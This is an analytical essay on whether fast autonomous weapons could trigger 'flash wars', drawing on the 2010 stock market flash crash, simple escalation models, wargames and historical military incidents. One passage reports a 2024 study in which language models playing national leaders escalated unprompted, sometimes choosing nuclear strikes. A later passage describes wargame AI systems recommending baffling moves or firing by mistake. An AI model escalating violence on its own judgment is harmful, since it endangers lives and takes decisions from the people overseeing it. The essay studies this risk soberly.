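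In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones close together during a severe political crisis. A swarm that hesitates may not survive, so both sides have programmed theirs to dodge or shoot back within a split second of any sign of attack. Then the software in one swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires. The other swarm faces a real attack and shoots back. Neither government has decided to attack, and neither could have tested the encounter beforehand, since that would have required the other side's software. This kind of escalation needs automated weapons on both sides, so Altmann and Sauer don't expect it in wars against an enemy that has none.

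Versions of this argument are now common. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies it to automatic retaliation policies, including nuclear ones. Retired US general David Petraeus and a co-author expect automated attackers and defences to provoke each other within minutes, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. Scharre compared the danger to a stock market "flash crash" in Foreign Policy (2018), and most later writers have used the same comparison.

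### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down because of the European debt crisis, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash that September. Its executive summary, which the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints, gives the times of some events to the second.

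At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The value of these contracts follows an index of large American companies. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had traded both manually and with several programs, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it used one program, which was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program finished in about 20 minutes.

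Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they cut this holding by about 2,000 while trading nearly 140,000 contracts. The fund's program based its selling rate on trading volume, so it sold faster. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes.

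With few other buyers left, the fast traders' programs began passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more. The price fell another 1.7 per cent.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports the view that the pause helped. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped more by interrupting the programs than by giving people time to think.

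Many individual shares were still falling. Trading firms had built automatic pauses into their own programs, and the sudden fall set these off. Staff had to decide whether to continue, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms switched to trading by hand but couldn't keep up when volume rose almost tenfold, and many others withdrew completely. With hardly any buyers or sellers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

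A pause that applied to every trader steadied the market in E-Mini futures, but firms that paused on their own made the market in shares worse. A navy that switched off its own weapons during a battle would be like those firms, except that the enemy could keep shooting. An exchange can halt all trading and cancel trades afterwards, but nobody can halt both sides of a war in that way or undo the sinking of a ship.

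The programs trading on 6 May apparently all worked as their owners intended, unlike Knight Capital's faulty program two years later. That makes the crash a good precedent for a flash war, but the official explanation is disputed. A critic writing in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* called it "pure speculation" that the fund's program and the fast traders had driven each other on, and wanted to see the effect in a simulation. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people in the industry also had doubts.

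The official figures partly support the critics. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes after it, while prices were rising. Rapid selling by this program therefore wasn't enough to cause a crash, and if it did cause one, it did so only when buyers were already scarce. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

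Writers on war tend to give a simpler account of the flash crash. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton call high-frequency trading programs the primary drivers and say the Dow Jones index fell by over 9 per cent in five minutes. The official summary doesn't single out those programs, and 9 per cent is roughly the index's total fall from the previous day's close.

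### A model of the exchange

A very simple model can show what a flash war would require, although predicting a particular encounter may well be impossible. The digital-rights group EFF went further in 2018, arguing that interactions between military AI systems would be "impossible to model".

Suppose that each side answers an attack with one g times as large. If the first attack has size 1, the first reaction has size g, the next has size g², and so on. The exchange dies out if g is below 1 and grows if g is above 1. If each reaction takes τ seconds and people step in after H seconds, the last reaction before they do has a size of about

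g^(H/τ)

If g is 1.1, each reaction is 10 per cent larger than the attack before it. With one reaction every ten seconds, there are 30 reactions before people step in after five minutes. The thirtieth is about 17 times the size of the first attack, and all the attacks together, including the first, add up to about 182 times its size. If people step in after one minute, the last reaction is only about 1.8 times the first attack. If each reaction takes ten minutes to reach its target, people who step in after five minutes do so before the first one lands. If g is 0.9, the thirtieth reaction is about 4 per cent of the first attack, so reacting quickly does little harm.

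The two sides may react differently. If one side answers each attack with a times the force it received, and the other with b times, the exchange grows only if a × b is above 1. A side that answers with 0.7 times the force it receives can therefore make the exchange shrink even if its enemy answers with 1.3 times, because the product is 0.91.

Slight restraint by one side may not be enough to prevent escalation. Altmann and Sauer mention a case from 2011 in which two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen, who was following the price, worked out the rules behind it. One program charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, while the rival charged about 1.27 times the price it saw. The price therefore rose by about 27 per cent each time both programs had adjusted it, which took roughly a day. Even at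 that slow pace, nobody stepped in for weeks.

This kind of exchange requires weapons that fire back at the attacker, which most automatic weapons in service don't do. A Phalanx, for example, shoots down the incoming missile but doesn't fire at the ship that launched it, so its g is zero. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced defensive systems can already target the source of incoming fire automatically.

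A commander who expects half the shots to miss may set g at 2, firing two for every one received. A force that fears losing its drones on the ground may launch them all, which can also push g above 1. Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest that software designed to win battles might escalate because that is the best immediate move, even if both sides end up worse off. Designers could forbid this by limiting each reply to the size of the attack, but if both sides try to match the other's attack and each overestimates it by 10 per cent, g is still 1.1.

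The model keeps g constant, although the 2010 crash suggests that the same program can be destructive at one moment and harmless a few minutes later. It leaves out defences that stop some shots, limits on ammunition, and losses that reduce a side's ability to reply. It also measures every attack by a single number, although sinking one crewed warship could matter far more than destroying a hundred drones. It stops when people step in, although they might decide to continue the fight.

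### Weapons that have to travel

The main objection to the flash-war argument is that weapons differ from trades. Programs can buy and sell the same contract thousands of times in a few seconds, but a missile must be within range of its target, takes time to arrive and can be used only once.

The model shows how much an attack's travel time matters. In these invented examples, each side replies as soon as an attack lands, g is 1.1, and people step in after five minutes.

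| Weapons | Distance | Speed | Flight time | Replies that land in five minutes | Size of the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones | 500 m | 50 m/s | 10 seconds | 30 | 17 |
| Anti-ship missiles, ships close together | 30 km | 300 m/s | 100 seconds | 3 | 1.3 |
| Anti-ship missiles, ships far apart | 150 km | 300 m/s | 8 minutes | 0 | – |
| Cruise missiles | 1,000 km | 250 m/s | 67 minutes | 0 | – |

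However, a side that can detect launches can respond before impact. Suppose two warships 150 km apart each carry eight anti-ship missiles and can see the other's launches through aircraft overhead. If each automatically fires one missile ten seconds after the other's launch, both run out after about two and a half minutes, when the first missile is still nearly six minutes from its target. The crews have plenty of time to realise that something has gone wrong, but this helps only if their missiles can still receive an order to turn away or self-destruct.

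This exchange would be short because the ammunition runs out, but sixteen missiles in the air between two navies would still be a serious battle.

The example is somewhat contrived, because a ship with eight minutes before impact has little reason to let software fire back after ten seconds. Its officers can use most of that time to find out what is happening. The pressure is greater if the ship first detects a missile at the horizon, about a minute away, but its urgent task is still to shoot down the missile. It can usually decide later whether to attack the other ship. Long flight times therefore protect against a flash war partly by making automatic retaliation less attractive.

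In the remaining kinds of fighting, the pace depends more on decisions than on travel time. Drones fighting at close range are the clearest case, though their numbers and the size of the area limit the damage. Lasers and microwave weapons hit almost instantly and can keep firing as long as they have power, but they need a clear line to the target. Jamming also takes effect at once. It rarely destroys anything, but it can cut the link people would use to stop a weapon, which lengthens H.

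Cyber operations may be the most worrying case, because programs can be copied easily and don't need to be physically transported. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre said he expected the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI there, since logistics don't slow it down as they slow physical warfare. Still, attackers have often needed weeks or months to get into a well-defended network, so an exchange lasting seconds would have to use access that both sides had prepared in advance.

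Armed forces also have the strongest reasons to automate in these areas. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said his country would delegate lethal authority only for "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare". He was trying to reassure people, but cyber and electronic warfare are among the areas where the objection from travel time is weakest.

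### A short exchange and a long war

Defenders of the flash-war argument can accept most of this objection. Their best reply is that a few minutes of automated fighting could set off a slower war that people then fight deliberately. In the two-warship example, the automated fighting ends within eleven minutes, but each government may have lost a ship and hundreds of sailors. A cyber exchange might also spread by accident to the computers a country uses to detect nuclear attacks, and its leaders might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

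Such exchanges may also become more frequent. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a fight. Rivals of similar strength would then have more small conflicts, each of which could grow. This seems plausible, though it depends on leaders believing that a conflict will stay small.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that many faster decisions by machines could add up to a faster war, leaving leaders less time to think. But it also notes that automation might give them more time. For instance, software that quickly compares data from several sensors could expose a false alarm before leaders act on it.

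The reply works, but it gives up the most dramatic part of the claim, that machines would fight a whole war before anybody noticed. Instead, they would cause a very bad incident, and whether it became a war would depend on how leaders reacted. Ordinary accidents can do this too, but automated forces could make the incident bigger and make both sides look like deliberate attackers before anyone contacts the other side.

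### No flash war so far

No flash war has been recorded. Dozens of countries have had automatic defences against missiles for decades, which is decent evidence that weapons of this type don't start runaway exchanges. It is much weaker evidence about weapons that would shoot back at an attacker, since very few opposing forces have had them. In the same 2025 interview, Scharre said that most drones in Ukraine were still under remote control and did not cooperate with one another. He expected it to take several decades before swarms fought each other along a whole front. It may happen sooner, given how quickly both armies in Ukraine have been adding autonomy. A small flash war there might also be hard to notice, because the two sides are already attacking each other as much as they can.

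Simulations haven't yet shown how two automated forces would react to each other in a crisis. Programs fought each other in the AlphaDogfight trials, but every round began with the two aircraft already at war, so the trials couldn't show how a peaceful encounter turns into a fight. No published exercise seems to have put two autonomous forces in a crisis that either could leave without shooting, although armed forces may have run one in secret.

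The closest published experiment used language models in place of weapons. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of a model play the leaders of eight invented countries. Each turn represented a day, and the models could send messages, make trade deals, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models tested showed statistically significant escalation early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear attacks.

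The experiment suggests that software can escalate without anyone telling it to. But the models are now old, and the experiment couldn't test whether speed matters because it allowed one decision a day. It is also weak evidence about how a drone or a missile battery would behave, since its designers give it much narrower rules for shooting back.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton want the Pentagon to simulate how automated forces escalate. Engineers could run copies of their own systems against each other, add false alarms, and measure how quickly each reply comes and how large it is relative to the action that prompted it. This would be cheap compared with the weapons, and a ratio well above 1 would be a good reason to change the software. A ratio below 1 would be weaker evidence of safety, because the other side's software might behave quite differently from the copies.

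## How an unintended attack can widen a conflict

The fifth premise in the chain is that leaders widen the war, or strike first, because they fear what the other side will do next. Evidence on how leaders react to attacks is fairly reassuring when only machines have been lost, but much less so when people have died.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Fighting can escalate by becoming more intense or by spreading, for instance to another region or into cyberspace. *Back to the Brink*, by the Dutch think tank HCSS, calls the first vertical escalation and the second horizontal escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, instead sorts escalation by its cause.

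Escalation is deliberate when leaders knowingly widen a conflict. In November 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian jet near the Syrian border. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg recounts in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Escalation is inadvertent when a deliberate act crosses a threshold that the attacker did not recognise. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Laird, 2020) describes a scenario set in about 2030, in which NATO is driving a Russian invasion force out of the Baltic states. NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast, and regards this as conventional warfare. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow might conclude that NATO is targeting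 its nuclear weapons and use them while it still can.

Accidental escalation starts with an act that no leader ordered. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy said the United States should bomb the Cuban batteries if they fired on more planes.

An attack by a malfunctioning weapon would be unauthorized, like the actions of the officers in Cuba, but any retaliation would be deliberate. If the weapon's owner doesn't yet know that it has fired, the retaliation will look like an unprovoked attack.

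### Noticing the attack and finding out who did it

Before a government can respond to an attack, it has to notice the attack, find out who was responsible and judge whether they meant it, and autonomy makes each of these steps harder.

The crew of a warship that has been hit will report it if they can, but an uncrewed submarine may go silent, and its owner may not know for days whether the cause was an enemy attack or a leak. Governments can also receive warnings of attacks that never happened. Ariga (2026) points out in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* that a warning of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would probably pass through several automated systems before a person saw it. A fault in any of them could produce a false alarm.

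The attacker also has to notice the mistake, and a weapon with no data link, like the drones at Zaporizhzhia, can't transmit any sign that it has hit the wrong target. The government that launched it might deny the attack in good faith and then look dishonest when somebody finds the wreckage.

Wreckage and radar tracks often show where a weapon came from, but an autonomous weapon has no crew to capture and may have no radio signal to trace. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes long-range underwater drones as harder to trace to their owner than crewed submarines, and lists this as an advantage. It is useful for spying, but in a crisis it could lead a government to blame the wrong country.

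False reports increase the risk of escalation. During the short conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, social media on both sides filled with misinformation, some of it generated by AI. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), the misinformation pushed both countries towards more aggressive positions.

### "The machine did it"

A government whose weapon has malfunctioned will want to say so, but a government that attacked on purpose might make the same claim.

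Suppose the victim initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. The other side would certainly claim an accident if there was one, and would make the same claim 80 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack. Hearing the claim then raises the probability of an accident from 50 per cent to only about 56. Now suppose the other side also switches off every weapon of that type. It would do this 80 per cent of the time after an accident but only 10 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack. The probability of an accident then rises to about 91 per cent.

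These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an explanation needs to be backed by a sacrifice, such as switching off the weapons. That is hardest to do in a crisis, when it could leave a fleet undefended. The victim's initial estimate of the chance of an accident also matters. If it had been 10 per cent, because the two countries were already close to war, the same claim and shutdown would raise it to only about 53 per cent.

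Two incidents in the Persian Gulf fit this pattern. After Iraq attacked the USS *Stark* in 1987, it apologised and said its pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian ship. The United States, which favoured Iraq in its war with Iran, accepted the explanation. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 a year later, the American government also called it a mistake, but Iran said it was deliberate.

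A similar dispute followed in September 2025, when about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, but the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, publicly rejected that. The drones killed nobody, and Poland consulted its NATO allies but did not retaliate.

Software logs could in principle settle such arguments, but armed forces keep their targeting software secret, and an enemy would suspect that the logs were forged. If a shared fault caused dozens of weapons to attack at once, the attack would also look very much like a planned operation.

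Some governments might also undermine in advance the excuse that an attack was a mistake. Keating describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz in which Kennedy enforces the blockade of Cuba with machines programmed to fire on any ship that tries to cross it. This might deter the Soviet Union, because nobody could expect Kennedy to back down at the last moment. But if Kennedy had advertised that the machines would fire without asking him, Moscow would be unlikely to believe that one of them had fired by mistake.

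### Wargames with automated forces

The best-known attempt to see how leaders would respond is a wargame from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the US government. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, describes the game. It was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons.

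Junichi Fukuda, in a 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo, summarises the moves:

1. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. This did little harm because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on it.
2. American and Japanese warships exercised around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences on fully automatic. China just watched.
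3. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began an unrestricted submarine campaign and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game.
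7. China fired a large missile salvo at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". RAND's summary adds that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda's account supports the point about surprise better than the one about speed. The blockade that the AI recommended confused the Americans, but humans apparently decided, after several provocations, to sink the submarine. None of the events he lists obviously had to happen within seconds. The missile defences set to automatic, which come closest to the usual picture of a hair-trigger machine, provoked no reaction.

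RAND's more useful finding is that escalation seemed less likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, because people could intervene and the losses were easier to bear. Japan and the United States mostly fought this way. China left many decisions to AI while keeping crews in its submarines, which RAND considered the most dangerous combination. But the Japanese and American approach let China decide when to escalate, and commanders may not accept that.

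One game can't prove much, because it could end in major escalation even if games like it rarely do. RAND did not publish a matching game without AI, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation the machines caused. The machines were also imaginary, so people had to decide how they would behave. The game was more useful for finding possibilities that a planner might miss, such as a blockade that fits a computer's calculations but baffles the other side.

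A newer game, which Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025, has similar limits. Keating took part in the game, in which Americans played Chinese military leaders during a crisis over Taiwan. Players could switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of all the ships in the area and had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. His group switched it on but required a person to approve any shot. In the game, the system malfunctioned anyway, fired on an American vessel and killed some of those aboard. American politicians demanded retaliation, and US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy.

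The malfunction and the American reaction were scripted, so they aren't evidence about how often such systems fail or how Washington would respond. The players' choices are better evidence, and every group kept a person in the loop, however bad the crisis became. It is less certain that real officers would do the same with missiles in the air. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes an earlier Hoover game that put 107 experts on the American side of a similar crisis, mainly to compare them with language models.

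### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Unlike RAND, Lin-Greenberg ran several games that differed in one respect. He recruited 28 people with American military experience and divided them into seven teams, each acting as a US planning cell. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small propeller plane, and that its crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

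All three teams that had a crew killed recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. This is strong evidence for such a small experiment, because if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be the ones with dead crews is 1 in 35.

The discussions also differed. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But even the teams that chose strikes tried to limit them. One picked aircraft hangars, hoping to avoid casualties, and another chose a single missile launcher.

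Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar incident. They too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Deaths therefore don't explain the whole difference, and putting someone's life in danger may be enough to prompt a stronger response.

The results are limited because all the players were from one country, Katunia could not hit back, and the teams dealt with only one shootdown. Lin-Greenberg expects patience to run out if an enemy keeps destroying drones. One of his teams wanted fighter jets to escort future drone flights, which would mean that pilots could be shot down too.

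More importantly for autonomous weapons, he did not vary who or what decided to fire the missile, only what it hit. If an autonomous battery mistakenly shot down a crewed aircraft, the side that lost it would be in the same position as the three teams that chose strikes. The milder response to drone losses helps only if the weapon hits an uncrewed target.

On this reading, his results fit RAND's quite well. In RAND's game, Japan and the United States tolerated the loss of an uncrewed ship but acted after also losing uncrewed aircraft. Wong said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

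### The Global Hawk over the Gulf

A real crisis closely resembled Lin-Greenberg's experiment. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft worth about $130 million. President Trump prepared to bomb three Iranian sites, but wrote the next day that he had called off the attack ten minutes beforehand. A general had told him that about 150 people would probably die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of a drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

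The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. This is probably right, but the loss of the drone still almost led to air strikes. The decision against them depended partly on an estimate of Iranian deaths that arrived just in time, and in a faster crisis the estimate might have arrived too late.

An Iranian general said afterwards that his forces had also been tracking a crewed American patrol plane with about 35 people on board, and had chosen not to shoot at it. If so, Iranian officers understood that the distinction between crewed and uncrewed aircraft mattered most to Washington. An autonomous battery would make that distinction only if it were part of its target profile. The two aircraft have roughly the same wingspan, so a sensor might not reliably tell them apart by size.

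### Can a machine show restraint?

During a crisis, leaders often hold back to signal that they want to stop, for instance by pausing air attacks while diplomats talk. Laird warns that an autonomous weapon programmed to use every tactical opportunity might respond to a pause by attacking harder. It might also treat a show of strength as preparation for an attack. In its study, RAND likewise expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. James Johnson, a researcher on nuclear strategy whom Keating interviewed, notes that a system could escalate in these ways without malfunctioning, because it may not have been designed to look for a way out of the crisis.

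This is a sound objection to putting a machine in charge of a campaign. It matters less for a ship's missile defence, which fires only at incoming missiles and so doesn't need to interpret a diplomatic pause. Most weapons fall between these two cases. A drone that is searching for targets and can't be recalled is dangerous when a pause begins, because it may still attack.

People also misread signals, partly because they are afraid of dying. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo when he had no contact with Moscow and American ships were dropping depth charges around him. A machine has no life to protect, and its owners can set it to hold fire even if that means losing it.

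The case for holding fire can be put roughly in numbers. Suppose a ship detects something that is hostile with probability p. Losing the ship would cost L, and destroying an innocent aircraft would cost A. If firing always works and not firing at a hostile target always means losing the ship, it makes sense to fire only when

p > A / (A + L)

If losing the ship is as bad as destroying an airliner, the threshold for firing is 50 per cent. If the ship has no crew and losing it is only a tenth as bad, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent. Removing the crew therefore greatly reduces the harm risked by holding fire.

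But commanders don't have to use that freedom. They could set an uncrewed ship to fight until it sinks, or decide that its missiles are too valuable to lose. An enemy who knows the ship will hold fire may also attack it more readily. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players who expected little retaliation were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

Machines can also be more predictable than people, which makes their behaviour easier to interpret. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports on a wargame in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the Hoover Institution gave both sides large uncrewed forces in the South China Sea. The experts concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its own uncrewed craft even if China did not. Chinese pilots have caused dangerous incidents in crewed aircraft, including a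 2001 collision with an American spy plane in which the Chinese pilot died.

### Fewer deaths but more incidents

Like Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Lin-Greenberg worries that machines will make small conflicts more common. In *Game of Drones*, an early summary of his research, he argued that drones make conflicts more frequent but less intense. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that he still sees a "moral hazard" in drones.

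Drones could raise or lower the total risk of war, depending on how much more common they make armed incidents and how much they reduce the chance that each one escalates. If incidents became five times as common but each was a tenth as likely to grow into a war, the risk would halve. If each was a third as likely, the risk would rise by about two-thirds. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

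### When leaders hold back

Past incidents, some accidental and some deliberate, suggest that deaths make retaliation more likely but far from certain.

| Incident | Deaths | Military response |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet officers shoot down an American spy plane over Cuba, 1962 | 1 | None, but Kennedy was prepared to bomb after another attack |
| North Korea shoots down an American surveillance plane, 1969 | 31 | Large deployment of US forces, no strike |
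| An Iraqi jet hits the USS *Stark*, 1987 | 37 | None against Iraq |
| The USS *Vincennes* shoots down Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | None openly |
| American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | None |
| Turkey shoots down a Russian drone, October 2015 | 0 | None openly |
| Turkey shoots down a Russian jet, November 2015 | 2 | Air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels |
| Iran shoots down an American Global Hawk, 2019 | 0 | Cyberattack, after Trump called off an air strike |
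| Russian jets force down an American drone over the Black Sea, 2023 | 0 | None |

Only one of the six deadly incidents led to air strikes, and those strikes avoided Turkey itself. The list is short, covers well-known cases and leaves out incidents that did start wars, so it can't give a reliable rate of escalation. Still, governments have repeatedly held back from war after incidents that killed dozens or even hundreds of people, when they believed the explanation, had more urgent enemies or were too weak to retaliate. Iran, for example, was losing ground to Iraq when the airliner was shot down in July 1988, and it accepted a ceasefire about two weeks later.

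A mistake by an autonomous weapon is therefore most likely to widen a conflict if it kills people, comes after other attacks, and happens between rivals who already expect war. Such rivals would find an honest explanation hard to believe, and a fault shared by many weapons could cause several deadly attacks within minutes. If only drones are lost, leaders will probably hold back, at least the first few times. But most warships still carry crews, about 300 people on a destroyer, so one mistaken missile could kill far more people than died on the *Stark*.

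## Whether fast autonomous weapons reward striking first

Leaders sometimes start a war because they expect an attack and think they will lose less by moving first. The fifth premise in the chain includes this possibility, but the incidents above are weak evidence about it because in each of them someone had already fired. A confrontation has crisis stability if neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears attack. Fast weapons could undermine that stability without malfunctioning, by making a first strike more effective or waiting more dangerous.

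### When it pays to strike first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to a householder taking a gun downstairs at night and finding an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, put the choice into a formula. Let P be the value a side places on peace, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, and S the value of a war in which the other side does. Assume that P is above F and F is above S, so that nobody actually wants a war. If q is the side's estimate of the chance that the other will attack, waiting is worth

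(1 − q)P + qS

and striking is worth F. Striking is therefore the better choice when

q > (P − F) / (P − S)

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk".

Suppose a side values peace at 0, being struck first at −100, and striking first at F. If a first strike would destroy part of the enemy's force, F might be −40, and the side does better by striking if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 40 per cent. A weapon that makes surprise attacks more effective might raise F to −20, which lowers the threshold to 20 per cent. If most of the enemy's force would survive and hit back, F might be −95, and striking makes sense only if the side thinks an attack is more than 95 per cent likely.

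Ellsberg applied the idea to missiles the United States was placing in Europe, which stood in the open, could not move and took a long time to launch. Because the Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, the missiles added little to American retaliation, but they would do great damage if the United States fired first. They made S much worse for Moscow and left F almost unchanged. If S falls from −100 to −200 while F stays at −40, the Soviet threshold drops from 40 to 20 per cent. Missiles meant to deter an attack could therefore make one more likely. Ellsberg preferred weapons that were hard to destroy, such as missiles on submarines.

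The formula leaves out options other than waiting or attacking, such as dispersing forces or telephoning the other side. Nobody can measure P, F and S precisely, and a frightened leader may not calculate at all. Ellsberg described his own framework as, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions". The formula also leaves out the chance that both sides attack at once. In one of Schelling's examples, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5 and being surprised −0.5, which gives a threshold of 33 per cent. Schelling values simultaneous attacks at 0, so an attacker can't count on getting 0.5, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

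The value of q also depends on what the other side fears. Schelling asked whether two rational players would frighten each other into war, and in the version of the paper in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) he concluded that they mostly would not. Suppose each side has a known chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally. With the values above, if that chance is 20 per cent on each side, neither has a reason to attack deliberately, both know this, and the risk does not rise. If it is above 50 per cent on either side, both attack at once, with no gradual spiral between the two outcomes.

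Fear can build gradually if both sides rely on warning systems that make mistakes. A side that expects an attack will demand less evidence before it reacts, so it will miss fewer real bombers but mistake more seagulls for bombers. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to demand less evidence too.

If an autonomous weapon fires when a match score passes a threshold, a commander who fears a surprise attack has good reason to lower that threshold. The enemy can't see the setting, and Schelling pointed out that this makes an agreement to use cautious settings hard to enforce.

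### Why speed and swarms might lower the threshold

Schelling returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence* (1966), arguing that the most dangerous confrontation is one in which each side expects to win if it is quick and lose if it is slow (the passage is reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation*, 2026). His example is 1914, when European armies mobilised by railway and stopping halfway was dangerous. But Gavin notes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that historians now dispute that strict mobilisation schedules caused that war, so 1914 is a weaker precedent than it once seemed.

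Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to create the same kind of pressure. In a crisis, the owner of a swarm that the enemy could destroy on the ground may have to use it or lose it. They also think swarms would make a planned surprise attack more tempting, because the attacker risks no soldiers, the drones may be cheap enough to throw away, and a defender struggles to stop many of them coming from different directions.

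In a Pentagon test in October 2016, fighter jets released a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones that coordinated their own flight. Drones that small can carry only a few hundred grams, so they wouldn't destroy an army, but they could kill political leaders or damage antennas and sensors, leaving the victim less able to respond. If both sides have such weapons, F rises and S falls for each. A change in F from −40 to −30 and in S from −100 to −150 would halve the threshold to 20 per cent.

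Horowitz analysed the problem in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". His talk on it, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, separates two features of autonomous weapons, faster operation and less human control over choices in battle. Speed can tempt a country to strike first. Fighting at machine speed can also mean losing faster, as he argued at an event summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*. A country that expects a surprise attack to defeat it within hours has a strong reason to strike first.

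The incentive to strike first depends largely on what a surprise attack could disable. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argues that relying on central computer networks makes armed forces more powerful but also more vulnerable (discussed in Grauer 2020, *Article Review 137*). An opponent then has an incentive to strike first to exploit the weakness, and the force that relies on the network has an incentive to strike before losing it. A swarm whose drones coordinate among themselves would be less exposed than one that takes orders from a single command post.

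### Why they might help the defender

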